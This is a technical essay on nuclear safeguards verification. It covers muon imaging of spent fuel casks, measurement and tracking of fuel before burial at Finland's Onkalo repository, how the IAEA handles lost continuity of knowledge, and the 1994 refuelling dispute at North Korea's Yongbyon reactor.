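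In 2016, Durham and colleagues tested muon scattering on an MC-10 cask at Idaho National Laboratory, with 18 of the cask's 24 slots full. They placed two detectors, each 1.2 m square, on opposite sides of the cask and measured for about ten days at each of nine combinations of positions. They then compared the average deflection in each column of slots with a simulation of a full cask.

| Column | Slots | Assemblies present | Result |
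|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Consistent with an empty cask, but with few muons |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 standard deviations below a full cask |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1.6 standard deviations below |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 2.3 standard deviations below |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | Too few data for a firm conclusion |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | No usable data, because wind shook the detector |

The test clearly detected the three missing assemblies in column 2. The result for the single missing assembly in column 4 is weak, since column 3 was 1.6 standard deviations low with nothing missing. Durham and colleagues attribute column 3's low result partly to muons that crossed the emptier columns next to it. Even without such errors, a threshold of 2.3 standard deviations would give about six false alarms in 100 full casks with six columns each. Another month of measurement would halve the uncertainty, making the same shortfall in column 4 equal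 to 4.6 standard deviations.

The whole test took about 90 days, just within the timeliness goal. It was slow because the detectors stood beside the cask and could use only muons that arrived at a low angle. They recorded between 40,000 and 90,000 tracks in each combination of positions. That many muons would hit a detector of the same size lying flat on the ground in less than seven minutes. Radiation from the fuel slowed the test further, because filtering out its false signals removed about half of the tracks. The researchers expect a purpose-built instrument to be about four times as fast.

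The European project MUTOMCA built larger detectors and took them to a working store at Grafenrheinfeld in Germany. Bonomi, Andreetto and colleagues (2023), in *Muon tomography for re-verification of spent fuel casks (the MUTOMCA project)*, describe two modules, each with 183 gas-filled tubes 4.5 m high, and a frame that moved the modules around the cask. From 18 January to 24 February 2023, the team measured two CASTOR V/19 casks, a German design with 19 slots. One was full of spent fuel, and the other had three fuel-free dummies near the centre.

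*Results on re-verification tests of spent fuel casks with muon tomography* (Bonomi, 2025) describes the outcome as the first muon reconstruction from real data in an interim store. BGZ, the company that runs the store, reports that the images revealed the dummies. *Experimental results of muon tomography of spent nuclear fuel casks* (Andreetto, Aymanns and colleagues, June 2026) reports that the absorption method worked well and could distinguish fuel from dummies, but that the scattering method performed significantly worse on real data than in simulations. The paper also examines the detectors' limited range of angles as a constraint on the images.

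This is the best evidence so far that muon imaging can find individual dummy assemblies in a closed cask. But a test with three dummies in one cask is too small to establish how often the method would miss one, and Andreetto and colleagues still call the method a potential candidate for re-verification.

### Faster measurements and better dummies

Simulations give much shorter times. In *Cosmic ray muon computed tomography of spent nuclear fuel* (2016), a detector that completely surrounded the cask located missing assemblies in less than two days. The method in *Fast verification of spent nuclear fuel dry casks using cosmic ray muons* (2021) checked only whether the cask was full, without producing an image, and detected one missing assembly in about an hour. However, the method in *Analysis of Spent Nuclear Fuel Imaging Using Multiple Coulomb Scattering* (2016) could identify a missing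 row but not one missing assembly in an upright cask.

More recent simulations test whether muons can image individual rods. Braunroth, Berner and colleagues (2021), in *Muon Radiography to Visualise Individual Fuel Rods in Sealed Casks*, conclude that this is possible in a reasonable time, depending on where the rod is. Pérez Prada (2026) simulated 75 hours of measurement on a cask with a tenth of its rods missing, using detectors above, below and around it. The side detectors seemed to matter more than those above and below. *Residual diffusion for fine-structure enhancement in low-count accelerator-based muon imaging* (2026) instead models an artificial beam of 5,000 MeV muons in place of cosmic rays. Such a beam would remove the limit on the number of muons but require a suitable accelerator at the store.

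These times are probably too optimistic for a real storage facility. The simulated detectors often cover more of the cask than any detector yet built, and the Grafenrheinfeld results show how much performance can drop with real data.

A diverter could also use better dummies than those at Grafenrheinfeld, which contained no fuel rods. Muon imaging responds to density and heavy elements, not to radioactivity. Lead is close to uranium dioxide in both density (11.3 versus 11.0 g/cm³) and radiation length (0.56 versus 0.61 cm), so an assembly with lead in its rods would look almost normal in a muon image. Lead emits no neutrons, so a radiation measurement might reveal it, but two lead dummies in a cask of 24 would reduce the total signal by only about 8%. A partial defect test at loading would detect such dummies much more easily, but it cannot rule out a later exchange.

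Measurement speed matters less if only one cask has a broken seal, because casks normally stand undisturbed for years. If the seals and cameras failed across a store of 100 casks, an instrument that took 22 days per cask would need about six years to check them all. Inspectors would have to use several instruments or measure only a sample.

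## Encapsulation plants and geological repositories

If the seals on a dry cask fail, operators can, as a last resort, return the cask to a pool and open it, but they can't do this after final disposal. Finland plans to weld its spent fuel into copper canisters, place them about 430 m down in bedrock and fill the tunnels with clay. It will then be practically impossible to measure the fuel again, but the fuel will still contain plutonium and safeguards will continue. Inspectors will have to rely on measurements made before burial and on evidence that nobody has reached the fuel since.

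According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the Olkiluoto facility may take up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. If 1% of the uranium has become plutonium, the full repository would hold 65 tonnes of plutonium, or more than 8,000 significant quantities. Each canister would hold about 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

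This plutonium remains dangerous after burial. After 300 years, only about 0.1% of the caesium-137 remains, so the fuel is much easier to handle, but less than 1% of the plutonium-239 has decayed. Sandia once proposed withdrawing buried fuel from verification when nobody can measure it any more. Lindgren, af Ekenstam and colleagues (2021), in *Safeguards Challenges at the Back-end of the Fuel Cycle*, point out that the current comprehensive safeguards agreements do not allow this.

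### The last measurement

STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, intends to measure every assembly before disposal, using two instruments stacked in one rack in the storage pool.

Passive gamma emission tomography (PGET) gives inspectors the most information they can get about individual rods. It works like a medical scan, except that the radiation comes from the object itself. *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a ring with a 33 cm hole for the assembly. Two banks of 91 detectors each rotate around the fuel. Each detector sits behind a narrow slit, so it registers gamma rays from only one direction. Software combines the readings from all angles into a cross-section that shows each rod.

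Rods in the middle are the hardest to see because the fuel around them absorbs their radiation. Suppose each rod in the way lets through a third of the gamma rays. After eight rods, the fraction left is

(1/3)⁸ ≈ 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,600

The software therefore has to reconstruct absorption as well as emission. Having both images also helps inspectors recognise substitute rods, which *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Emission and Attenuation in Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2019) considers alongside missing rods.

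| In the rod's position | Gamma emission | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | Strong | Strong |
| Water, because the rod is missing | None | Weak |
| Fresh fuel | Practically none | Strong |
| Another material made radioactive in a reactor | Strong | Moderate |

The IAEA approved PGET for inspections in 2017. Between then and 2025, Finnish campaigns measured 155 assemblies that had cooled for between 1.9 and 42 years. *Fuel rod classification from Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2020) reports that the method can detect a single missing rod in a wide range of assembly types, which is much better than the fork detector, which reveals only large differences. However, this result does not measure how often PGET would miss rods deliberately replaced with substitutes. Each cross-section also covers only one height, so inspectors need several to rule out a rod that someone has shortened.

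Even an imperfect method is effective if it measures every assembly. At 17 g of plutonium per rod, a diverter would need about 470 rods to obtain a significant quantity. If PGET missed 90% of single missing rods, it would still detect about 47 of the 470. A diverter would do better to take only central rods, where PGET is weakest, so its performance on those rods matters more than its average performance.

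Gamma rays from europium-154 could give a clearer image of the centre of an assembly because they penetrate fuel better than those from caesium-137. But europium-154 has a half-life of 8.6 years, so only 20% remains after 20 years and 4% after 40. *Nuclear fuel imaging using position-sensitive detectors* (2024) states that current methods cannot use these gamma rays and proposes better detectors. Rimppi and colleagues are more optimistic and report promising tests on some assemblies that had cooled for 20 years.

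The companion method, passive neutron albedo reactivity (PNAR), shows whether the assembly contains fissile material. Neutrons leave the fuel, slow down in the surrounding water and plastic, and bounce back. If the assembly contains fissile material, the returning neutrons split more nuclei and release more neutrons. The operator counts the neutrons, then slides a cadmium shield around the fuel to absorb the returning neutrons and counts again. If the detectors register 104,000 neutrons without the shield and 100,000 with it, the PNAR ratio is 1.04.

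Most of the Finnish assemblies had ratios between 1.03 and 1.05, compared with a theoretical 0.97 for an assembly that cannot multiply neutrons. This difference makes it easy to tell whether fissile material is present. Working out how much is harder because the ratio also depends on factors such as the fuel's cooling time and its position in the reactor, according to Rimppi's 2025 talk, *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland*.

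### From the pool to the tunnel

After the measurement, staff take the fuel to the encapsulation plant, load it into a canister and weld on the lid. The canister has an iron core and a copper shell 5 cm thick. Canisters for fuel from the two older Olkiluoto reactors weigh 24.5 tonnes, according to OKdiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026). A lift takes the canister down, and a vehicle places it in a vertical hole lined with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. Staff later fill the tunnel with more clay and plug the end.

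The table matches the usual safeguards devices to these steps.

| Step | What covers it | If the evidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Final measurement | PGET and PNAR | Measure again |
| Transfer to the plant | Seals on the transport cask; cameras | Measure again at the plant |
| Loading and welding | Cameras and radiation monitors | Measure again before the lid is on; afterwards, someone would have to cut the canister open |
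| Identification of the canister | Its number and loading record; possibly a laser scan of the weld | Repeat the scan |
| Descent | Cameras and radiation monitors at the shaft | Check the canister's identity before emplacement |
| Emplacement | Inspectors' visits and the record of each hole | Check the identity while the canister is still accessible |
| Backfill | The rock, the clay and the monitored openings | No practical way to check the canister |

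If inspectors lose track of fuel during transport, they can use PGET at the encapsulation plant, where the measurement takes place in air. Tests show that PGET works well in air too. PNAR depends on the surrounding water, so STUK would have to replace the water with plastic or use a fork detector instead. Fuel from the Loviisa power plant travels much further, so STUK might choose to measure it at Olkiluoto even if inspectors have kept track of it.

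A canister's weld is harder to copy than its number. In the 2023 IAEA article *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories*, Lam Redondo names laser scanning of the lid weld as a technique that could show whether anyone has opened the canister.

Small failure rates matter because there are so many canisters. The earlier calculation of dual C/S used illustrative failure rates of 2% for one system and 0.23% for two with some shared causes of failure. At those rates, one check on each of 3,300 canisters would leave 66 results unresolved with a single system and about eight with two. Reopening eight casks in a surface store to resolve the doubt would be expensive, but if the canisters were already behind clay, the doubt would probably remain.

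The inspectorates therefore want to find problems before the next irreversible step. Murtezi, Zein and colleagues, who include staff of the IAEA, Euratom, STUK and the operator, Posiva, describe several layers of sensors along the route. The sensors send data to the inspectorates' headquarters for comparison with Posiva's declarations in near real time. The inspectorates must give their approval at set points for the process to continue without interruption.

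This protects the record but creates time pressure. A transfer campaign runs continuously for several days, so a faulty sensor or a slow reviewer can hold up the whole plant. Murtezi and colleagues examine fallback options for cases where the inspectorates cannot give approval. A sensible precaution would be a monitored area where a doubtful canister can wait while others go ahead.

After burial, inspectors have far fewer backup options. Lindgren and colleagues write that there is no "proven, practical and clear 'plan B'" for equipment failures and questionable observations over the decades of operation. Digging up a canister to answer a safeguards question would also damage the barriers that keep the waste safe.

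### Checking the tunnels and the rock

An operator could try to bring a canister back up, dig an undeclared way out, or build a hidden underground chamber for opening canisters. Cameras and radiation monitors can cover the ramp, the lift and the other shafts. A weighing scale at the ramp could help show that a vehicle returning to the surface is empty.

Inspectors rely on design information verification for the tunnels themselves. Safeguards checks at Onkalo began with the excavation in 2004, and inspectors have scanned the tunnels with lasers since 2014. They can scan a tunnel only while it is open, because neither scanning nor visual inspection can show whether anything has changed behind the backfill.

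Excavation also leaves evidence on the surface. An undeclared tunnel 200 m long, 4 m wide and 4 m high would produce about 8,600 tonnes of rock, or more than 400 loads for a 20-tonne truck. Satellite images might show a new rock heap, road or building. But while Posiva is still digging declared tunnels, the extra rock could go onto the heap from those tunnels, so images would be more useful for finding a second entrance some distance away.

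Seismic sensors can detect blasting and drilling. Differences in when the vibrations reach each sensor are used to locate the source. Vibrations travel through hard rock at about 6 km a second, so a timing error of 5 milliseconds shifts the estimated location by roughly 30 m. That might be accurate enough to distinguish a blast in a declared tunnel from one a few hundred metres outside the repository.

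Lam Redondo mentions seismic monitoring as a way to detect undeclared penetrations of the rock and perhaps reduce inspections. Lindgren and colleagues, who work mostly for the Swedish and Finnish regulators, oppose using it as safeguards evidence. They argue that it might show whether the repository is intact but is unlikely to show whether a signal came from an undeclared activity. Confirming a signal's cause could require drilling into the rock that is supposed to isolate the waste.

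They also reject monitoring for krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when someone cuts open fuel. Its half-life is 10.75 years, so about 8% is left after 40 years of cooling. Nearby reactors and reprocessing plants abroad also release krypton into the air, and this background level varies with the wind. An alarm sensitive enough to detect krypton from old fuel might therefore be set off by krypton from these other sources.

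### A closed box or a monitored interior

The IAEA's 2011 model approach for repositories included possible geophysical monitoring. Lindgren and colleagues prefer to treat the bedrock as containment. Inspectors would verify what goes in, guard the openings and check the open tunnels, but install no permanent equipment underground. Damp, radiation, heavy machinery and power failures would threaten such equipment over the repositories' expected operating lives of 45 years in Sweden and 100 in Finland. If the rock became unstable, technicians might not be able to reach the equipment.

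For the canisters, treating the repository as a closed box and monitoring its openings seems the better choice. A camera in a backfilled tunnel would show only clay, and its cable would have to pass through the barriers. A canister of almost 25 tonnes cannot leave unnoticed through an opening that inspectors monitor well.

Lindgren and colleagues' approach is weakest in the rest of the rock, where a state could dig a secret tunnel. To cover that possibility, they rely heavily on the IAEA's wider conclusion that the state has no undeclared nuclear activities. The IAEA has to renew that conclusion every year, and the plutonium will last for thousands of years. If the agency could no longer reach that conclusion in 2080, inspectors would want to know what had happened in the rock during the preceding years, but they could not collect those data afterwards.

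Seismic data would therefore be worth keeping from the start, even if a signal alone never stops the operation. Scientists already use geophysical methods to show that the rock is suitable for disposal, so the extra cost should be modest. Automatic alarms still face the regulators' objection that nobody has established a long-term baseline for these sites or agreed what would count as a safeguards event.

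A state that wanted to recover the fuel after a repository closed would have to dig for it. According to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Posiva began building the Onkalo repository in 2004 and reached disposal depth in 2010. A state could dig faster, but it would need a large, visible site. Satellite images and occasional visits might therefore provide most of the assurance that the fuel is still in place after closure.

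### Finland and Sweden in late 2026

On 22 October 2026, the Finnish government granted Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository. Disposal cannot begin until STUK completes another inspection, and Posiva has not given a detailed schedule. In August, Posiva still hoped to be ready by the end of the year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026).

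Posiva sealed five test canisters and moved them underground in an encapsulation trial (Kraev, 2025, *Finland Completes Key Trial For World's First Deep Geological Nuclear Waste Repository*). Rimppi said in October 2025 that the safeguards concept was ready and most of the equipment was in place. In late August 2026, Posiva drilled the first hole intended for a canister of real fuel. The hole is 8.4 m deep and took about ten hours to drill (Nuclear News, 2026, *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository*).

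Sweden is further behind and does not yet have an operating licence, since Finland's is the first of its kind. The Swedish government had not yet approved the system when Lindgren and colleagues wrote in 2021. A TerraDaily article, written before STUK published its favourable assessment of Onkalo in August 2026, named Sweden among the countries building repositories.

| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
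| Planned amount of fuel | Up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium | About 12,000 tonnes |
| Encapsulation plant and repository | Same site | Two sites |
| Final measurements | STUK measures every assembly | The operator, SKB, measures; the regulator, SSM, oversees |
| Main extra difficulty | Long journey for the Loviisa fuel | Every canister has to travel between sites; the fuel is more varied |

In Sweden, continuity of knowledge must be maintained while the closed canister is transported, so seals and surveillance on the transport casks matter more than in Finland. An unexplained gap in the record during transport would raise doubts about a canister that nobody plans to open.

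In Finland, STUK supervises Posiva and is responsible for the national system, Euratom applies European Union safeguards, and the IAEA verifies that Finland meets its international commitments. *Potential SG equipment infrastructure for the Geological Repository in Finland* describes the three inspectorates' joint work on equipment requirements that would let each draw its own conclusions. They also planned the equipment together with the buildings, which Ames, Barroso Junior and colleagues (2021) present in *Achieving Safeguards Objectives for the Encapsulation Plant and Geological Repository in Finland* as a way to limit the burden on the operator.

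Sharing measurements saves work, but STUK belongs to the state the IAEA is checking. The IAEA therefore needs authenticated raw data, as it does with other joint-use equipment, and not just STUK's verdict that an assembly is complete. This is more important at an encapsulation plant than at a storage pool, where the IAEA could return later with its own instrument.

### Records for later generations

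Posiva expects to continue disposal until the 2120s and then close the repository. Responsibility for the fuel will pass to the Finnish state. World Nuclear News reports that Posiva must specify and store the data essential to final disposal so that the state can use them after closure.

A useful safeguards record has to link each assembly to its measurements, its canister and its position underground. Later inspectors would also need the PGET data, the weld scans, the surveillance results and an account of how each discrepancy was resolved. A list of canisters alone would show what people in the 2030s believed, but later inspectors could not use it to check whether those beliefs were correct.

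By the time the repository closes, the oldest records will be almost a century old. File formats and reading software will have changed many times. Today's signature algorithms may also have become insecure, so archivists would have to re-sign the records with a newer method while the old signatures were still trustworthy. If they waited too long, nobody could use the signature to tell an original from a later forgery.

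Separate archives at Posiva, STUK, Euratom and the IAEA would make it harder to lose or alter the record unnoticed. But the copies would need to be independent, because if all four came from the same faulty database, comparing them would not reveal its errors.

Sweden has to reconcile its figures as well. SKB plans to characterise its fuel again before encapsulation, mainly to decide how to fill each canister. Lindgren and colleagues warn that the results may differ slightly from the values Sweden has declared to Euratom and the IAEA. Such differences should be explained before burial, because an inspector in 2100 who found two plutonium figures for one canister could not measure the canister to determine which was right.

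## What happens when continuity of knowledge is lost

Inspectors lose continuity of knowledge when a seal breaks, a camera stops recording or a state keeps them out. If the material is still there and they can reach it, they can measure it again and start a new record. They cannot measure activity during the gap, such as how much a plant produced, and can only work out limits on that activity.

### From a broken seal to a conclusion

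If inspectors return to the plutonium store after four weeks and find the seal on the roof hatch broken, they first look for an innocent cause. Staff may have cut the seal to let firefighters in, or a falling branch may have snapped the wire. The IAEA expects to hear of a compromised seal or camera "by the fastest means available". A telephone call on the night of a fire gives inspectors a time to check against other evidence, though it does not prove the operator's account.

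The crane camera may provide that evidence. If its images are complete and genuine and show no lift through the hatch, inspectors only need to replace the seal.

If the camera failed too, inspectors ask the operator for crane logs, work permits and staff lists. A log might show that the crane was dismantled for 20 of the 28 days, which would leave eight days to explain. Because the operator keeps these records, inspectors can use them to decide what to check, but not as a substitute for checking.

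When continuity of knowledge is lost, inspectors re-verify the material, which the IAEA treats as the final way to resolve a containment and surveillance problem. In the store, they need to measure plutonium only where a lid seal has also failed.

The agency reports the results in stages. Usually within 60 days of an inspection, it sends the state a preliminary statement listing any discrepancies and whether inspectors have resolved them. After the operator's physical inventory, it sends a second statement with its technical conclusions for that material balance area. It reports its annual conclusion for the whole state to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency.

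If inspectors cannot re-verify the material, the agency may be unable to draw its usual conclusion. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* explains that the agency can draw this conclusion only if it finds no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities.

The IAEA can still draw the broader conclusion for a state when one check is missing. In its report on 2019, the IAEA (2020) noted that a planned verification at a research reactor in Sevastopol had not taken place, but it drew the broader conclusion for Ukraine because nothing else it knew raised a proliferation concern. In Libya, it remained unable to verify the status of previously declared material at one location, and it withheld the broader conclusion, stating only that declared material remained in peaceful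 activities. The IAEA gave no threshold in either explanation for how much evidence can be missing, so it seems to decide case by case.

### Inconclusive results, anomalies and diversion

| Term | Meaning | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive result | The evidence does not show whether anyone used a diversion path | The lights failed for two nights | Other evidence or re-verification |
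| Anomaly | An unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that restricts the agency's ability to draw a conclusion | Tool marks on a camera's housing; a refusal to let inspectors in | Investigation |
| Finding of diversion | The evidence shows that someone removed material from its declared use | Declared plutonium turns up in an undeclared workshop | A report to the Board |

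Missing material does not by itself establish diversion, since the operator may have lost it or miscounted. The IAEA first looks for an innocent explanation. If it finds none, it may determine that the material is "unaccountably missing", but that finding does not establish who took it or why.

An inconclusive result can become an anomaly without any new sign of wrongdoing. The agency's examples of possible anomalies include failure to attain a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason", so a lightning strike could in principle lead to an anomaly just as a locked door could. A diverter could stage an accident, and inspectors know equally little about the material in both cases, so there is reason to treat them alike, even though this may seem harsh on an honest operator.

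The Board can act without proof of diversion. Under paragraph 19 of the model comprehensive agreement, it may report a state to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place.

The IAEA can withhold a conclusion about a state without accusing it of wrongdoing. In mid-2025, 13 states with little or no nuclear material still had an old form of agreement that suspends most of the IAEA's right to verify, so the IAEA no longer draws a conclusion for them, regardless of their conduct.

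### How often the devices fail

The agency's electronic equipment seems to break down rarely, but its reported availability of more than 99.9% is based on failures per use, so the number of breakdowns this implies depends on what counts as a use. At one failure per 1,000 uses, the agency's 1,300 or so cameras would fail once or twice a year in total if a use is one camera running for a year, but about 475 times a year if a use is one camera running for a day.

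The IAEA attributes this reliability to preventive maintenance, modular designs and redundancy. Redundancy also affects how failures are counted, because one recorder's failure need not count as a system failure if another takes over.

Earlier equipment was less dependable. Richter reports that the first Canadian system to record several cameras together needed so much maintenance that it was eventually replaced. Some inspectors had to develop surveillance film in their hotel bathtubs, with mixed results. But a bundle counter installed at a CANDU reactor in 1975 ran for years without failure.

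Availability is a poor measure of how often inspectors get an inconclusive result, because a working camera counts as available even when the room is too dark for it to record anything useful. The figure also excludes passive seals, of which inspectors verified over 17,000 in 2021. There seems to be no public figure for how often these seals break or corrode.

The extra inspection effort required by an inconclusive passive seal is uncertain, but it can be roughly estimated. In 2018 an average verification activity in the field took about four and a half days. If each inconclusive seal requires one extra activity of that length, it adds about four and a half days of inspection effort.

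| Share of 17,000 seals that are inconclusive | Extra activities | Extra days in the field | Compared with the 2018 total of 13,612 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 | 77 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 170 | 765 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 850 | 3,825 | 28% |

Inspectors can often deal with a failed seal during a planned visit, and a second device may make re-measurement unnecessary, so the actual cost of a failure is probably lower for most seals. It is much higher for a few, such as one on a cask that nobody can open on site.

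### Measuring a stock again

A stock is the material or equipment that exists at a given time, such as the fuel in a store. Inspectors can measure it again even if they have no record of the past year.

Take a store of 20 spent fuel casks whose seals have all failed, with no camera to cover the gap. Each cask contains more than ten significant quantities of plutonium, so a single emptied one would matter. If a diverter has emptied one and inspectors check *n* casks at random, the probability that they find it is

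*n*/20

Checking ten casks gives a 50% chance. For a 90% chance, inspectors have to check 18, so sampling saves almost nothing. If the diverter had emptied two casks, checking 14 would be enough, because the chance of missing both would be

(6 × 5) / (20 × 19) ≈ 8%

But inspectors do not know how many casks to look for, and one is already too many.

These figures assume that the measurement always detects an empty cask. If it missed one in ten, the probability would fall to 0.9 × *n*/20, and inspectors would have to check all 20 casks to reach 90%.

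A partial surveillance record reduces the number of casks inspectors have to check. If a camera covered 12 of the casks throughout, they need to check only the other eight. At 22 days per cask with a single muon instrument, that would take 176 days, compared with 396 days for 18 casks. Both are longer than the three-month timeliness goal for spent fuel, so inspectors could recover their knowledge of the stock and still miss the deadline for detecting a diversion.

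If inspectors find all the casks full, using a method that can distinguish fuel from dummies, they know that the fuel is there now but not whether anyone opened a cask in the meantime. This hardly matters for spent fuel, because a diverter who had extracted the plutonium could not have put the original fuel back.

Losing continuity of knowledge matters more when it happens at two stores at the same time, because the operator could show inspectors the same fuel twice. Inspectors should visit both stores at once, or seal each cask in the first store before going to the second.

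Sometimes the nuclear material still exists but nobody can reach it. By the end of 2019, more than eight years after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant, inspectors had re-verified about 83% of the material that was on the site when the accident happened. According to the IAEA, the rest was in the three damaged reactor units. Staff had just removed some fresh fuel from the Unit 3 pool, and inspectors verified it as it came out.

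The agency uses remote cameras, radiation detectors and frequent short-notice inspections to make sure that none of the inaccessible fuel leaves the damaged units without its knowledge. These measures cannot establish how much material is inside. The agency has since drafted guidelines for safeguards at facilities after nuclear accidents, which were under review in mid-2025.

### Putting limits on a history

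A new measurement cannot replace a missing record of what happened over a period, such as how many parts a workshop made or where it sent them, because the parts may no longer be there.

Consider a workshop that can make up to 100 centrifuge parts a month and that nobody has monitored for 12 months. Its output over that time lies somewhere between

0 and 12 × 100 = 1,200 parts

The operator later declares 700, but any number in the range is possible. Inspectors can test the declaration only against records, materials and interviews.

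Suppose suppliers' invoices show that the workshop received enough metal for 1,000 parts, and inspectors find enough for 100 still in the store. They also find 650 new parts. In previous years, between 10% and 25% of the metal became scrap. The table shows how each piece of evidence narrows the range.

| Evidence added | Possible output | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and length of the gap | 0–1,200 | Nobody added machines |
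| Enough metal for 900 parts has gone | 0–900 | Inspectors know about every delivery |
| 650 new parts are present | 650–900 | Workers made all of them during the gap |
| 10–25% of the metal became scrap | 675–810 | The scrap rate did not change |

All the evidence is consistent with the declared output of 700 parts, but also with an output of 810. Inspectors therefore cannot rule out 110 undeclared parts, which is more than the workshop can make in a month. They counted only 650 parts, so they also have to find out what happened to the other 50 that were declared.

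Each limit is only as good as its assumption. If the operator had doubled the workshop's capacity halfway through the gap, the maximum based on capacity would be

(6 × 100) + (6 × 200) = 1,800 parts

A secret delivery of metal would raise the other upper limits too. Inspectors should therefore look for evidence that the operator did not produce, such as a supplier's own accounts or the electricity company's bills. Interviews can help them find it. A machinist might mention a night shift missing from the records. But staff who depend on the operator for their jobs may repeat the official account.

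Recovered monitoring data are much more valuable. If images from four of the 12 months survived and showed 240 parts leaving the machines, the limits based on capacity would become 240 and 1,040 (240 + 8 × 100). Each month of recovered images narrows the range by 100 parts, without relying on anything the operator says.

### Building a new baseline

Inspectors who return after a long gap need a new baseline, a verified starting point from which to resume the record. In *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, Finch, Chernikova and colleagues describe continuity of knowledge as something inspectors must first attain and then maintain. Replacing broken seals is therefore not enough if nobody has verified what is behind them.

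A sensible first step is for inspectors to restart the cameras and seal whatever the operator does not need to move. This stops the gap from growing and prevents double counting. The operator then submits a full declaration before learning what inspectors have found. Inspectors identify and measure the items, compare the results with the declaration and the last verified inventory, and apply new seals as they go.

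In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025) recommends first separating the uranium recovered from a damaged site by composition and enrichment, using the IAEA's records from before the attacks as the reference. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the agency, thinks doubts about whether Iran's declarations are correct and complete might persist even then.

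The workshop shows why such doubts last. Suppose inspectors had verified a stock of 2,000 parts before the gap. The operator declares that it made 700 more and installed 500 in machines, where inspectors can see them. The stock should now be

2,000 + 700 − 500 = 2,200 parts

Inspectors count 2,200 parts, which confirms that the declaration matches what the operator has shown them. But the count would be the same if the workshop had made 800 and hidden 100.

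Once the cameras are running again, inspectors can count every part that leaves the machines. Even after ten years of these counts, there could still be up to 110 undeclared parts from the gap. Only evidence about the gap itself, such as a supplier's ledger or the hidden parts, would reduce this uncertainty. A second gap of the same kind would raise the possible total to 220.

How much the missing parts matter depends on how many a useful secret plant would need. If it needs 5,000 centrifuges with one such part in each, 110 missing parts are a minor concern. If it needs only 100 centrifuges, the new baseline cannot rule out that the state already has enough parts.

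## Monitoring the freeze at Yongbyon, 1994 to 2002

The IAEA began full inspections at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, in 1992, and soon found signs of undeclared plutonium. In 1994, North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about that plutonium. The agency then monitored the idle complex for eight years, until North Korea cut the seals and expelled the inspectors.

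North Korea had declared that it separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes how the agency's samples contradicted this. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, so the americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was last purified. Samples from the plant's glove boxes suggested runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The agency could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright, who also used intelligence information, thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg.

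In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, but from then on it let inspectors do little more than maintain their seals and cameras.

### The 1994 refuelling

The reactor at issue produces about 5 megawatts of electricity (MWe) and started up in 1986. North Korea said almost all of the original fuel was still inside. If it had secretly replaced the fuel around 1989, the old rods could have supplied enough plutonium for a bomb.

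To find out whether the reactor had been secretly refuelled in 1989, the agency wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions. Fuel in the centre of a reactor absorbs more neutrons than fuel at the edge. Suppose a rod in the centre accumulates one unit of exposure a year and a rod at the edge half a unit. After eight years, an original rod from the centre would have eight units, while one loaded there in 1989 would have only five. But an original rod from between the centre and the edge could also have five. A measurement of five units is therefore evidence of a secret refuelling only if inspectors know where in the reactor the rod had been.

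On 12 May 1994, North Korea told the agency that it had started unloading fuel. It had said the work would take two months, but it used a new machine and, according to an IAEA official, worked around the clock. By 27 May almost half the fuel was out. Three days later, the *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (1994) repeated the agency's warning that the chance to select and secure rods would "be lost within days". On 2 June the agency declared that it was too late to do so.

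North Korea proposed another method in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). The operators put 40 rods from four neighbouring channels into each basket and recorded the basket's place in the storage pond. Inspectors could later work out each rod's position from its gamma radiation and the calculated distribution of neutrons in the reactor.

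This method is partly circular because, to infer a rod's position from its radiation, inspectors would have to assume how long it had been in the reactor, which is what they were trying to establish. The basket records would limit the error, but inspectors had not seen the first baskets filled. North Korea still disputed the agency's verdict, calling it a "hasty conclusion" in a letter that its ambassador to the United Nations circulated (Pak, 1994). A British minister told the UK Parliament that Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, saw no technical or safety reason for starting in May and thought North Korea could have paused at any time.

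The agency's equipment worked throughout. Two cameras covered the reactor hall, two more covered the storage building, and a counter registered rods in the transfer channel. With these devices, the agency could confirm that the rods leaving the reactor reached the pond, but not how long they had been in the reactor.

### What the Agreed Framework froze

Former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 and helped restart negotiations. On 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. The United States agreed to arrange for North Korea to receive two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003 and, in the meantime, 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year. North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related plants within a month, and eventually to dismantle them.

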